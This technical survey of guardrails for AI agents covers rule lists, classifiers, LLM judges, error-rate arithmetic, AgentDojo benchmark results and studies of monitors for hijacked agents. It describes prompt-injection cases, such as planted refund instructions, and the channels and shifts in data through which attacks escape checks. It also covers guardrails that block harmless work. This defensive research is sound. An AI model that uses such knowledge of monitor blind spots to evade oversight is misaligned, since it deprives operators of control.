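# Guardrail classifiers and allow and block lists for AI agents: missed attacks, false alarms and outdated rules

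## What guardrails check in an agent's traffic

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model proposes a call, such as a mailbox search, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another call or gives its final answer. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow, block or flag a piece of this traffic, or escalate it to a person. Developers add guardrails because hostile text still sometimes misleads the models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites the Gray Swan arena, a contest in which attackers made 272,000 attempts to get 13 frontier models to follow planted instructions. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

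Some guardrails are fixed lists of what may or may not pass, and others are trained models that score text or actions for danger. Either kind can miss an attack or block harmless work, and fixed lists also become outdated as tools and attacks change. How well a guardrail performs depends first on the information it receives, which varies a good deal between points in the agent's loop.

### One request, from message to refund

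Suppose an employee of an online shop types "refund the customer who wrote last week" to an agent with access to the shop's mailbox, order records and payment system.

A guardrail can check the user's message for a jailbreak, which is a user's input meant to make a model break its developer's rules, or for a request unrelated to the shop. This message is harmless and names no customer, amount or account. The check runs before the agent opens the email, so even an accurate verdict on the message gives no protection against what the agent reads afterwards.

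Before the model picks a tool, it reads each tool's name, list of arguments and description of what the tool does. When an outside supplier provides the tools, it also provides these definitions, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) surveys products that check agents and lists Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit among those that scan tool definitions. Such a scan takes little computation because it can run once, before any task, but it misses malicious code behind a harmless description.

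The mailbox search then returns the customer's letter. Anybody can email the shop, so the letter may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A check on tool results covers the full text, including any planted instructions. But genuine complaints also contain instructions, such as "send the money to my new card" or "reply by Friday", and no classifier can tell from the letter alone whether the employee wanted the agent to follow them.

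Next the model proposes the refund in a tool call with an order number, an amount and a destination account. This is the last chance to block the refund before the money is sent, and the guardrail can now check exact values instead of prose. A rule can cap the amount or refuse an account that does not appear on the order. But a refund to the attacker's account has the same form as a refund to the customer's, so a guardrail that receives neither the order record nor the employee's request cannot tell them apart.

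The agent may also pass part of the job to another agent, such as one that keeps the books, with a short summary of what to record. The summary no longer contains the letter's wording, so a false account number from the letter now looks like part of an ordinary instruction from the first agent, and a text check on the hand-off will detect nothing unusual. Whether any guardrail checks the second agent's tool calls depends on how the two agents are connected. Toyoda and colleagues count delegation as covered only where the sub-agent shares the first agent's dispatcher (the part of the harness that sends out tool calls) or inherits its enforcement settings.

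Guardrails check the final answer to the employee last. A check at this point can still hold back a reply that leaks another customer's address, but it cannot recover money the agent has already sent.

All of these checkpoints work only if the agent's actions travel through the expected channels, and often they don't. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect in the world, including a call to a remote tool server, a shell command, and a background process that keeps running after its call returns. A plain gateway, which relays traffic between the harness and its tool servers, checks one of the 15. The permission system inside a harness checks five. A monitor in the operating system's kernel, which every program goes through to reach files and the network, could in principle check 13 without further conditions, but it gets only file paths and network addresses,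 not the tool or task they belong to.

They then ran 15 fixed actions against real products. With both a harness's permission system and a gateway in place, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions (direct network connections, new processes, file writes, access to credentials) took effect unchecked. Those actions test only four of the 15 paths, so most of the map is based on analysis of the designs. The work also counts an action as checked if it went through a checkpoint, whether or not the decision there was right.

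### Two attacks and one shared channel

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares this to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as instructions. An agent has this weakness at every step, because each tool result goes back into the model's context.

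Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of the security foundation's list of risks for language-model applications, says it is. The programmer Simon Willison treats them as different attacks, and in a March 2024 post he objected to people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking (Willison 2024). Separating the two is more useful for guardrails because the attacks arrive by different routes. A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas the hostile text in an injection comes in through a tool, and the user is usually the victim. A guardrail that screens only user messages may therefore do well against jailbreaks but never check the text that contains an injection.

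Missed attacks can also do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot's bad answer stays on a screen until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent acts directly. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives examples in which a single tool call deletes a filesystem, sends secrets to an attacker, creates a lasting credential for a cloud account or installs a package with a back door. False alarms do more harm too. A chatbot's user can rephrase a blocked question, but if a guardrail halts an agent after it issues a refund and before it updates the order record, the shop's books no longer match its bank account, and nobody may be watching.

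### Rules, small classifiers and LLM judges

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of guardrail. An allow list lets through only what it lists and stops everything else or holds it for approval, while a block list stops only what it lists. An entry may be a tool, a web address, a payment limit or a text pattern, and how well the rules work depends heavily on how entries are matched. Rules need no model, so they add almost no delay or cost. They also give the same result every time, and an auditor can read them. However, they can check only what appears in the fields they inspect.

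Small classifiers trained on labelled examples give each item a score, and the guardrail flags items whose score reaches a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard is a compact classifier that detects injections and jailbreaks. Llama Guard, also from Meta, labels prompts and responses by category of harmful content; its first version was based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two detect different things, since a polite request to send the refund to a different account may well be an injection without fitting any category of harmful content. A classifier needs more compute than a rule, but one short pass per item takes little enough that a developer can screen every tool result. It can recognise rewordings that no list contains, as long as they resemble something in its training data.

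An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. It can read the employee's request, the letter and the proposed refund together and assess whether the refund serves the request. No other family of guardrail can do this from a plain description of the policy. Each item reviewed requires another model call, which adds a delay and a fee. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can tailor that text to the judge.

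Yang offers the most direct comparison of rules with judges. He divides dangerous actions into lexical ones, where the danger lies in a fixed piece of text such as a command to wipe a disk, and semantic ones, where harmful and harmless actions look alike. For example, the same upload command can send routine diagnostics or stolen data. On a held-out collection made up mainly of semantic attacks, his rules were right 48.1 per cent of the time, while four judges from two providers were right between 83.6 and 85.2 per cent of the time. To give rules a fair test, he then wrote more of them for cloud systems. Overall accuracy rose to 56 per cent, but it stayed at 29 per cent on database actions and 50 per cent on attacks through software packages.

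Where an upload is dangerous because of its destination, an allow list of destinations will often separate it from a harmless one, although the list fails when the attacker abuses a destination on it. Yang's conclusion that rules cannot separate semantic cases "by construction" is therefore too strong. The mix of cases in the collection also favours judges, and the whole comparison is one researcher's test of his own system on curated data. A judge does not always improve results. In Yang's earlier version, a judge that ruled on every action lowered accuracy to 88.0 per cent and raised the share of harmless actions flagged from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent.

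### What came from computer security

Most of these methods are old. Virus scanners compare files with signatures, short patterns taken from known malicious programs, and their makers must keep issuing new ones. Block lists work the same way and are also weak against anything new. Yang mentions two scanners, Rebuff and Vigil, that apply this method to language-model inputs by looking for known patterns and for similarity to a database of past attacks.

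Agent guardrails take the allow list from firewalls. A strict firewall refuses every connection that its owner has not listed, and several of the agent deployments that Toyoda and colleagues describe restrict the agent's network access in this way. The practice of monitoring behaviour from outside the program comes from intrusion detection, which watches a network or a machine for signs of an attack in progress. Its long-standing problem of overwhelming operators with false alarms has carried over too. These older methods only partly suit agents, because a firewall rule tests a port number or an address, which has a fixed meaning, while much of an agent's traffic is ordinary language, and an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

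### Counting the errors

Missed attacks and false alarms have standard measures. For example, a guardrail might check 1,000 invented tool results, 100 of which contain a planted instruction.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that pass, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, here 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent, so 36 per cent of the alarms were false. Precision falls steeply when attacks are rare in the traffic.

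Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5 per cent in this table. It is a poor guide on its own, since a guardrail that passed everything would score 90 per cent and catch nothing. Yang's results on a separate set of 630 actions show why the two kinds of error need separate figures. Rules alone were 95.4 per cent accurate, and adding a judge that could overrule them only when its confidence was high raised accuracy to 98.3 per cent. The gain came from the miss rate, which fell from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent while the false positive rate stayed at 2.1 per cent.

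### AgentDojo

These measures cover a guardrail's verdicts but not what then happens to the agent. A model may ignore an injection that the guardrail missed, and a false alarm may not ruin the task. Researchers therefore also run whole agents with and without a guardrail. In the work discussed here, they most often use AgentDojo, a test bed from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated environments that have working tools and invented data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill or counting the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The benchmark plants the attack in data that the agent will encounter during the user task, and it pairs each user task with every injection task in the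 same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, and all the added pairs are in the office environment.

| Environment | User tasks, 2024 | Injection tasks, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
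| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |

Ordinary program code checks whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

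Experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024 showed why attack success and task completion should be reported together. GPT-4o, the model they used for most tests, completed 69 per cent of user tasks when there was no attack, and carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7 per cent of the pairs of user task and attack. They then added a small classifier that read every tool result and aborted the run if it flagged anything. Attack success dropped to about 8 per cent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 50 per cent to 21 per cent. Some of that loss comes from the abort rule, since even a correct detection ends the user's task. The rest comes from false positives, which Debenedetti and colleagues found were too frequent.

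More recent guards show the same pattern. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, compares several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. Using the model's S1 mode as the guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed benign tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With its S2 mode, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 benign tasks. Judged by attack success alone, a guard made of fixed text patterns did best because it stopped every attack, but under attack the agent finished only 18 of 64 user tasks, compared with 42 with no guard.

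AgentDojo does not test every point where a guard can check an agent's traffic. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that none of its tools are malicious, so a good score does not show that a guard catches poisoned tool descriptions. Studies also place their guards at different points, so comparing their attack success rates does not show which guard is better. The 2024 classifier read tool results, while *StepGuard* (2026) puts its guard just before each tool call runs.

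Benchmark scoring also misses some attacks. An audit in *The Same Zero* (2026) found 11 attacks at the tool-call level that the official state checks had missed. *Bounded Agents* describes a related case in which the agent makes the attacker's call, but the benchmark records a failed attack because a precondition is missing. The attack success rate can therefore understate how often a guardrail lets dangerous calls through.

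The largest problem by now is the standard attack, a fixed message that claims to come from the user and asks for the attacker's task to be done first. Current models often resist it without a guardrail. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks against two undefended 2026 models, though it used only 20 banking pairs per condition. The models still proposed seven calls in the attacker's favour, which the authorisation gateway under test blocked. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against the undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The classifier PIGuard reduces that to zero, but it also lowers the share of tasks completed when there is no attack from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Because the fixed attack seldom succeeds against these models anyway, a score of zero is weak evidence for a guardrail, and PIGuard reduces completed tasks far more than it reduces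 successful attacks.

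## Thresholds, error rates and rare attacks

### From a score to a verdict

Classifier scores usually lie between 0 and 1. A developer can move the threshold for flagging without retraining anything, but each move trades one kind of error for the other. Take again the invented batch of 1,000 tool results, 100 of them with a planted instruction, in which the guardrail caught 80 attacks and raised 45 false alarms. If those figures came from a threshold of 0.5, a higher and a lower threshold on the same classifier might give these results:

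| Threshold | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless items flagged, of 900 | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 40% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 20% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 225 | 5% | 25% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more attacks but adds 36 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches only 15 more attacks and adds 180 false alarms, because the attacks missed at 0.5 have scores similar to those of ordinary text. The best threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause, which the score doesn't measure.

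A score of 0.5 rarely means an even chance of an attack, so 0.5 is not usually a natural choice of threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks are systematically overconfident. A model can therefore rank attacks above harmless prompts on average and still score many attacks below the strict threshold that a deployment needs. Akinrele and Gowda also compared several kinds of detector and found that the best one changed with the test data. Fine-tuned transformer models did best on data like their training set and on a general jailbreak set, but a plain word-frequency model stayed competitive on a set whose harmless prompts contain attack-like wording.

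### The ROC curve and the area under it

Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the guardrail flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains that a sensible detector's curve must lie above the straight line between those corners, because flagging items at random, without reading them, can reach any point on that line. A developer can also get any mix of two thresholds' error rates by picking one of the two at random for each item. If the curve dips below the straight line between two of its points, mixing those two thresholds therefore gives higher recall than a threshold in the dip, at the same false positive rate.

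Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Joining the three rows of the table and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, but nearly four fifths of that area lies at false positive rates above 25 per cent, where hardly anyone would run a guardrail. Two classifiers can have the same AUROC and differ a good deal at the low false positive rates that matter in practice.

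### A limit set by the information

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out how good the trade between misses and false alarms can get. The answer comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result that statisticians have used since 1933. Call the information that a guardrail has about a proposed action x. The likelihood ratio of x is

P(x | the action breaks the policy) / P(x | the action complies)

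or how many times more often x turns up with forbidden actions than with permitted ones. According to the lemma, a rule that blocks the actions with the highest ratios has the lowest false positive rate of all rules with the same miss rate. The reasoning is like shopping on a budget. Each kind of action that the guardrail blocks costs some false alarms and buys some recall, and the ratio is the recall bought per unit of false alarms. The best plan buys the highest ratios first and stops when it has enough recall, with a weighted coin toss for the last kind of action if blocking all of it would overshoot.

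Ray concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper can do better than this frontier using the same information. Extra information either lowers the frontier or leaves it unchanged. Without the order record, the ratio for the online shop's refund call is close to 1, and training on more examples will not change that. Adding the order record could, because it changes x itself.

The theorem describes the best possible rule, but a trained classifier may fall well short of it. Until the classifier reaches the frontier, better training can improve it without any new information. Ray's data provide weak evidence of this. Averaging the scores that three LLM judges gave to the same text produced an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, though Ray did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The frontier also depends on how often each x occurs in forbidden and permitted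 actions. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for real traffic, so a developer cannot easily tell how much a classifier could still improve without new information.

Ray also tested how much it helps a guardrail to know the source of an instruction. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo tasks and wrote two versions of each, with the same call and the same instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool result. Because the calls are identical, a guardrail that reads only the call must score 50 per cent at picking out the unauthorised version. Of three judges that were also given the source, only the largest could make much use of it. The judge with seven billion parameters scored 96.7 per cent, the one with three billion scored 56.1 per cent, and the one with half a billion scored exactly 50 per cent. These figures come from matched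 artificial pairs, so they don't estimate accuracy on natural traffic.

His test of Llama Guard 3 8B shows how much a classifier's miss rate can vary between two sets of examples. The model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has only one point on the plot. On a curated collection of 60 labelled actions, it flagged 85 per cent of the violations and 9 per cent of the permitted actions. On items from AgentDojo, it flagged 54 per cent of the injections and 10 per cent of the user tasks. The miss rate tripled, from 15 to 46 per cent, while the false positive rate barely changed. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content cover only part of what an agent's policy forbids.

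The AgentDojo items in this test were 97 user instructions and 35 attacker instructions, with no surrounding conversation or tool results. Without that context, an attacker's instruction to send a payment can read just like a user's. The 54 per cent therefore measures how well the model separates two lists of sentences, and its recall on full tool results could be higher or lower. The other judges also had trouble with these lists. Across 23 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.858, and larger models were not reliably better.

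Guaranteeing a low miss rate on this material meant blocking most or all of the permitted items. Ray used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known violations so that the average miss rate on new violations of the same kind stays under a target. A target of 5 per cent needs at least 19 known violations, but each half of his data held 17 or 18, so the method defaulted to blocking everything. At a target of 10 per cent, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of permitted items. The guarantee also no longer holds when an attacker makes violations look different from the ones used to set the threshold.

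### What the agent does after a block

An ROC curve does not account for what happens after each decision, but an agent often tries something else when a guardrail blocks a call. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a guardrail and whose judges have identical ROC curves. After a block, one system stops, while the other may propose a new violation. The second system needs more intervention to keep it safe, and no amount of data from unguarded runs can show which system a developer has.

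Ray then worked through a small model in which a blocked request can come back in another form. With the risk of an unsafe session held at 5 per cent, a single fixed threshold wrongly blocked an average of 1.137 permitted actions per session, while a guardrail that remembered its earlier scores and decisions wrongly blocked 0.551. These figures come from a model that Ray specified himself, but the reason for the gain is general. A request that looks innocent is more suspicious if the guardrail has just blocked a suspicious one.

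Ray tested the effect in a working agent by running a local seven-billion-parameter model on all 949 AgentDojo pairs, with and without a judge that scored every tool call before execution.

| Guardrail | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded, of 949 | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

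The smaller judge stopped most attacks because it blocked most activity, harmful or not. In the office environment, where no attack succeeded with or without a guardrail, it cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The larger judge did little harm to task completion, but its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance.

Ray reran the three environments in which attacks had worked and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail as proof that a block can lead the agent into a different attack, but some of them may be noise. On the same 389 pairs, 45 attacks succeeded without the guardrail in the first run and 38 in the rerun, which Ray attributes to the model server not always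 giving the same output. A block does change what the agent reads next, but it is unclear from these counts how often that change creates an attack.

### When attacks are rare

The batch of 1,000 tool results was one tenth attacks, and real traffic is likely to contain far fewer. Recall and the false positive rate need not change when attacks become rarer, since each concerns only one class of item. Precision does change. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, it is

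precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The top line is caught attacks as a share of all traffic, and the bottom line is the share of all traffic that the guardrail flags for any reason.

If an agent service handles 100,000 tool results a day and 10 of them contain an injection, a classifier with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless results, so its precision is 9 in 1,009, or 0.9 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, the same classifier would have a precision of 98.9 per cent.

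Better recall would hardly help here. Catching all 10 injections raises precision from 0.9 to 1 per cent. Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect, as the same traffic shows with recall held at 90 per cent:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

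Computer security had this problem well before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. The longer 2000 version illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it.

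Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, there would be some 100 false alarms a day and only two real ones, and he expected the security officer to stop looking. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support it. When he compared the requirement with published test results, every detector that looked for unusual behaviour and reported figures of this kind had a false positive rate at least ten times too high, though some other methods came close.

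Unlike Axelsson's detector, an agent's guardrail often blocks an item without asking anybody. This spares people from reading 1,000 false alarms a day, but it also keeps those harmless items from reaching the agent. In the example, the guardrail raises about 111 false alarms for each injection it catches, so it is worth having only if a successful injection does more than 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that every caught injection would otherwise have worked. If the agent's own model would have resisted 19 out of 20, the ratio rises to about 2,200. The guardrail may still easily be worth having for a payment system, especially where a false alarm only makes the agent ask the user for confirmation, but probably not for an agent that sorts a reading list.

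### Errors over a whole session

A user experiences a session, in which the guardrail may check a hundred items, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the checks err independently with false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

since (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n checks pass. Take f as 0.4 per cent, the rate that Anthropic reports for the permission classifier in its coding agent Claude Code. Over 100 checks, 0.996 to the power of 100 is about 0.67, so about 33 per cent of harmless sessions would contain a false alarm. At 1 per cent per check the share is 63 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless item in 2,000.

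Independence is a strong assumption, because false alarms probably cluster, for instance in the sessions of someone who works on security software and handles text full of attack terms. Fewer sessions then have a false alarm than the formula predicts, but those sessions have them repeatedly. Even without independence, the share of sessions with a false alarm cannot exceed n times f, which is 40 per cent here.

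Ray gives the same formula for misses. If a session contains H violations and the guardrail misses each with probability β, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The defender does better when an attack needs several steps that each look dangerous. With three such steps and a 20 per cent miss rate, all three pass only 0.8 per cent of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because a disguise that hides one step from a classifier may well hide the others.

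Long sessions also make guarantees harder to obtain. Ray's method divides the permitted risk by the number of steps, so it does not have to assume that the steps are independent. To keep the chance of a missed violation to 5 per cent over 100 steps, a developer must keep it to 0.05 per cent at each step, and needs at least 1,999 known violations to set that threshold. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division, but requires complete sessions that resemble future ones.

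### Detectors tested with rare attacks, new tools and new data

Research on intrusion detection identified a second problem besides the base rate. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training examples represent whatever the system will meet later. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that this assumption doesn't hold for detecting anomalies in network traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents for both problems in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*.

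The study began with an audit of eleven published evaluations, found through literature searches up to September 2026. In test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations did not test on data from a second source, and only one tested against attackers who adapt to the detector. The searches followed no registered protocol, so they may have missed relevant work.

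Their own experiments use recorded sessions. After a session ends, a detector reads its trace, which lists each tool call with its arguments and result. If the detector raises an alert, the trace goes to an analyst. Recall therefore measures how many hijacks the analyst can find afterwards, not how many a guardrail prevented. The attacker controls what the tools return but has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it. A more determined attacker could evade detection more often.

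Most of the training and testing used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. It contains attacked sessions, ordinary sessions and hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacked ones. The rest used recorded AgentDojo runs by five models from 2024 and early 2025, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

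The simplest detector is a logistic regression on ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the results. A combined version adds counts of how often the agent used each tool. A small recurrent network takes the tools in order as input, and a word-frequency model uses the full text of every step. Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data.

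They compared these trained detectors with AlignmentCheck, a prompt that Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall guardrails. For each step the agent takes, a language model receives the user's request and the earlier steps, and judges whether the new one serves some purpose other than the user's. The monitor never reads the tool results, so the injected text does not reach it directly, and its released rule flags a session if it flags any step. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift test sessions, with precision worked out for traffic in which 2 per cent of sessions are hijacked, the results were:

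| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77.1% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

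The combined model has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is only 7.6 per cent, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 15 of them real. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, precision falls to 0.4 per cent. The word-frequency model does far better, but only because it learned the wording of AgentDrift's templates.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used in testing. The combined model flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary sessions and 38.7 per cent of the hard negatives. At 2 per cent prevalence, its precision would be 11.7 per cent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent if all were hard negatives. A vendor could therefore triple a detector's advertised precision, without changing the detector, by testing it on easier harmless traffic.

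#### Tools absent from the training data

To imitate an agent that acquires new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. With every tool known, the sequence model ranked sessions best, followed by the combined model and then the behaviour model. The order changed when unknown tools made up somewhere between a quarter and a half of the tool calls, and it had reversed by the time every name was hidden. The behaviour model stayed at an AUROC of 0.830 because it never used the names, while the combined model fell to 0.787 and the sequence model to 0.674. The sequence model's false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent.

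Most of the reversal occurred because the training data contained no unknown tools, so the sequence model never learned how to treat its special input for them. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed the reversal. The repaired model kept an AUROC of 0.794 with every name hidden, and its false positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. When Abbasi and colleagues looked for the reversal in recorded AgentDojo sessions, holding out one environment at a time, it did not appear consistently. AgentDrift is an extreme case because no two of its domains share a tool.

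Thresholds failed more widely than rankings did. Another detector turns the text of each step into numerical coordinates, so it has no "unknown" input. It still ranked sessions well in domains it had not seen, but its threshold no longer suited them. In three of these domains, its false positive rate rose from 0.1 per cent to between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent, and in the other two, its recall fell to 34.5 and 62 per cent.

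An operator without labelled attacks can try to reset the threshold so that the detector raises its usual number of alerts. Resetting it with 200 sessions from a new domain lowered the combined model's average false positive rate to between 22 and 31 per cent. But at an attack prevalence of 2 per cent, the sequence model caught only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks after the same adjustment.

#### From one benchmark to another

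Detectors trained on AgentDrift performed no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined model flagged 22.4 per cent of the harmless sessions and 22.5 per cent of the hijacked ones. The same types of detector reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions can be classified. The two collections differ in their tools, attacks, labels and how their sessions were produced, and the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure. It also did not test detectors trained on AgentDojo against AgentDrift.

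AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on Llama and 0.934 on Claude. It had no training on either collection, although Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result. It was also the only detector that received the user's request. This fits Ray's argument about information, since it is hard to judge whether an action serves the user without knowing what the user asked for. But AlignmentCheck also runs on a far larger model than the other detectors, and the study did not separate the effect of model size from that of seeing the request.

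Even monitors that ranked sessions well did not produce usable alerts. On AgentDojo, the Llama version flagged 90 per cent of hijacked sessions and 17.3 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6 per cent when 2 per cent of sessions are hijacked. The Claude version flagged only 3.8 per cent of harmless sessions, for a precision of 32 per cent. The uncertainty range is wide, from 20 to 59 per cent, because the test included few harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the same Claude monitor, with the same prompt and decision rule, had a precision of 5.4 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues therefore advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

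## Why classifiers flag harmless text and miss unfamiliar attacks

Classifiers that screen single texts for prompt injection can learn the wording of their training data instead of the features that make a text an attack. Abbasi and colleagues' word-frequency detector did this with whole sessions. A classifier that associates certain words with attacks flags harmless text that contains them and misses attacks that don't.

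### Training on mixed collections

A developer usually starts with a small language model that has already learned general patterns of text and trains it further on labelled examples. For each example, the model outputs a probability that the text is an attack. The training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. The program goes through all the examples a few times.

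The loss depends only on the labels, so a classifier can reduce it by using any pattern that correlates with them, even one unrelated to the writer's intent. Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 30 per cent of a collection's attacks and 0.5 per cent of its harmless texts. If a fifth of the collection consists of attacks, a text containing "ignore" has a 94 per cent chance of being an attack, and a classifier that flags every such text will seldom be wrong in training. If only one text in 10,000 is an attack, as may be true of an agent's traffic, the chance is 0.6 per cent. It would be even lower for a coding agent, because programmers often write about ignoring files and warnings. Researchers call this kind of pattern a shortcut.

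The makers of earlier injection guards had released their models but not their training data, so Li and Liu (2024) combined 20 public datasets to train *InjecGuard*. The résulting set contained about 61,000 harmless texts, largely ordinary requests to chatbots, and 15,666 injections. Of the injections, 5,000 came from a single prompt-hacking contest and only 111 from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in tool results. This mix reflects what was public, which may differ considerably from what an agent reads.

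### NotInject and the word "ignore"

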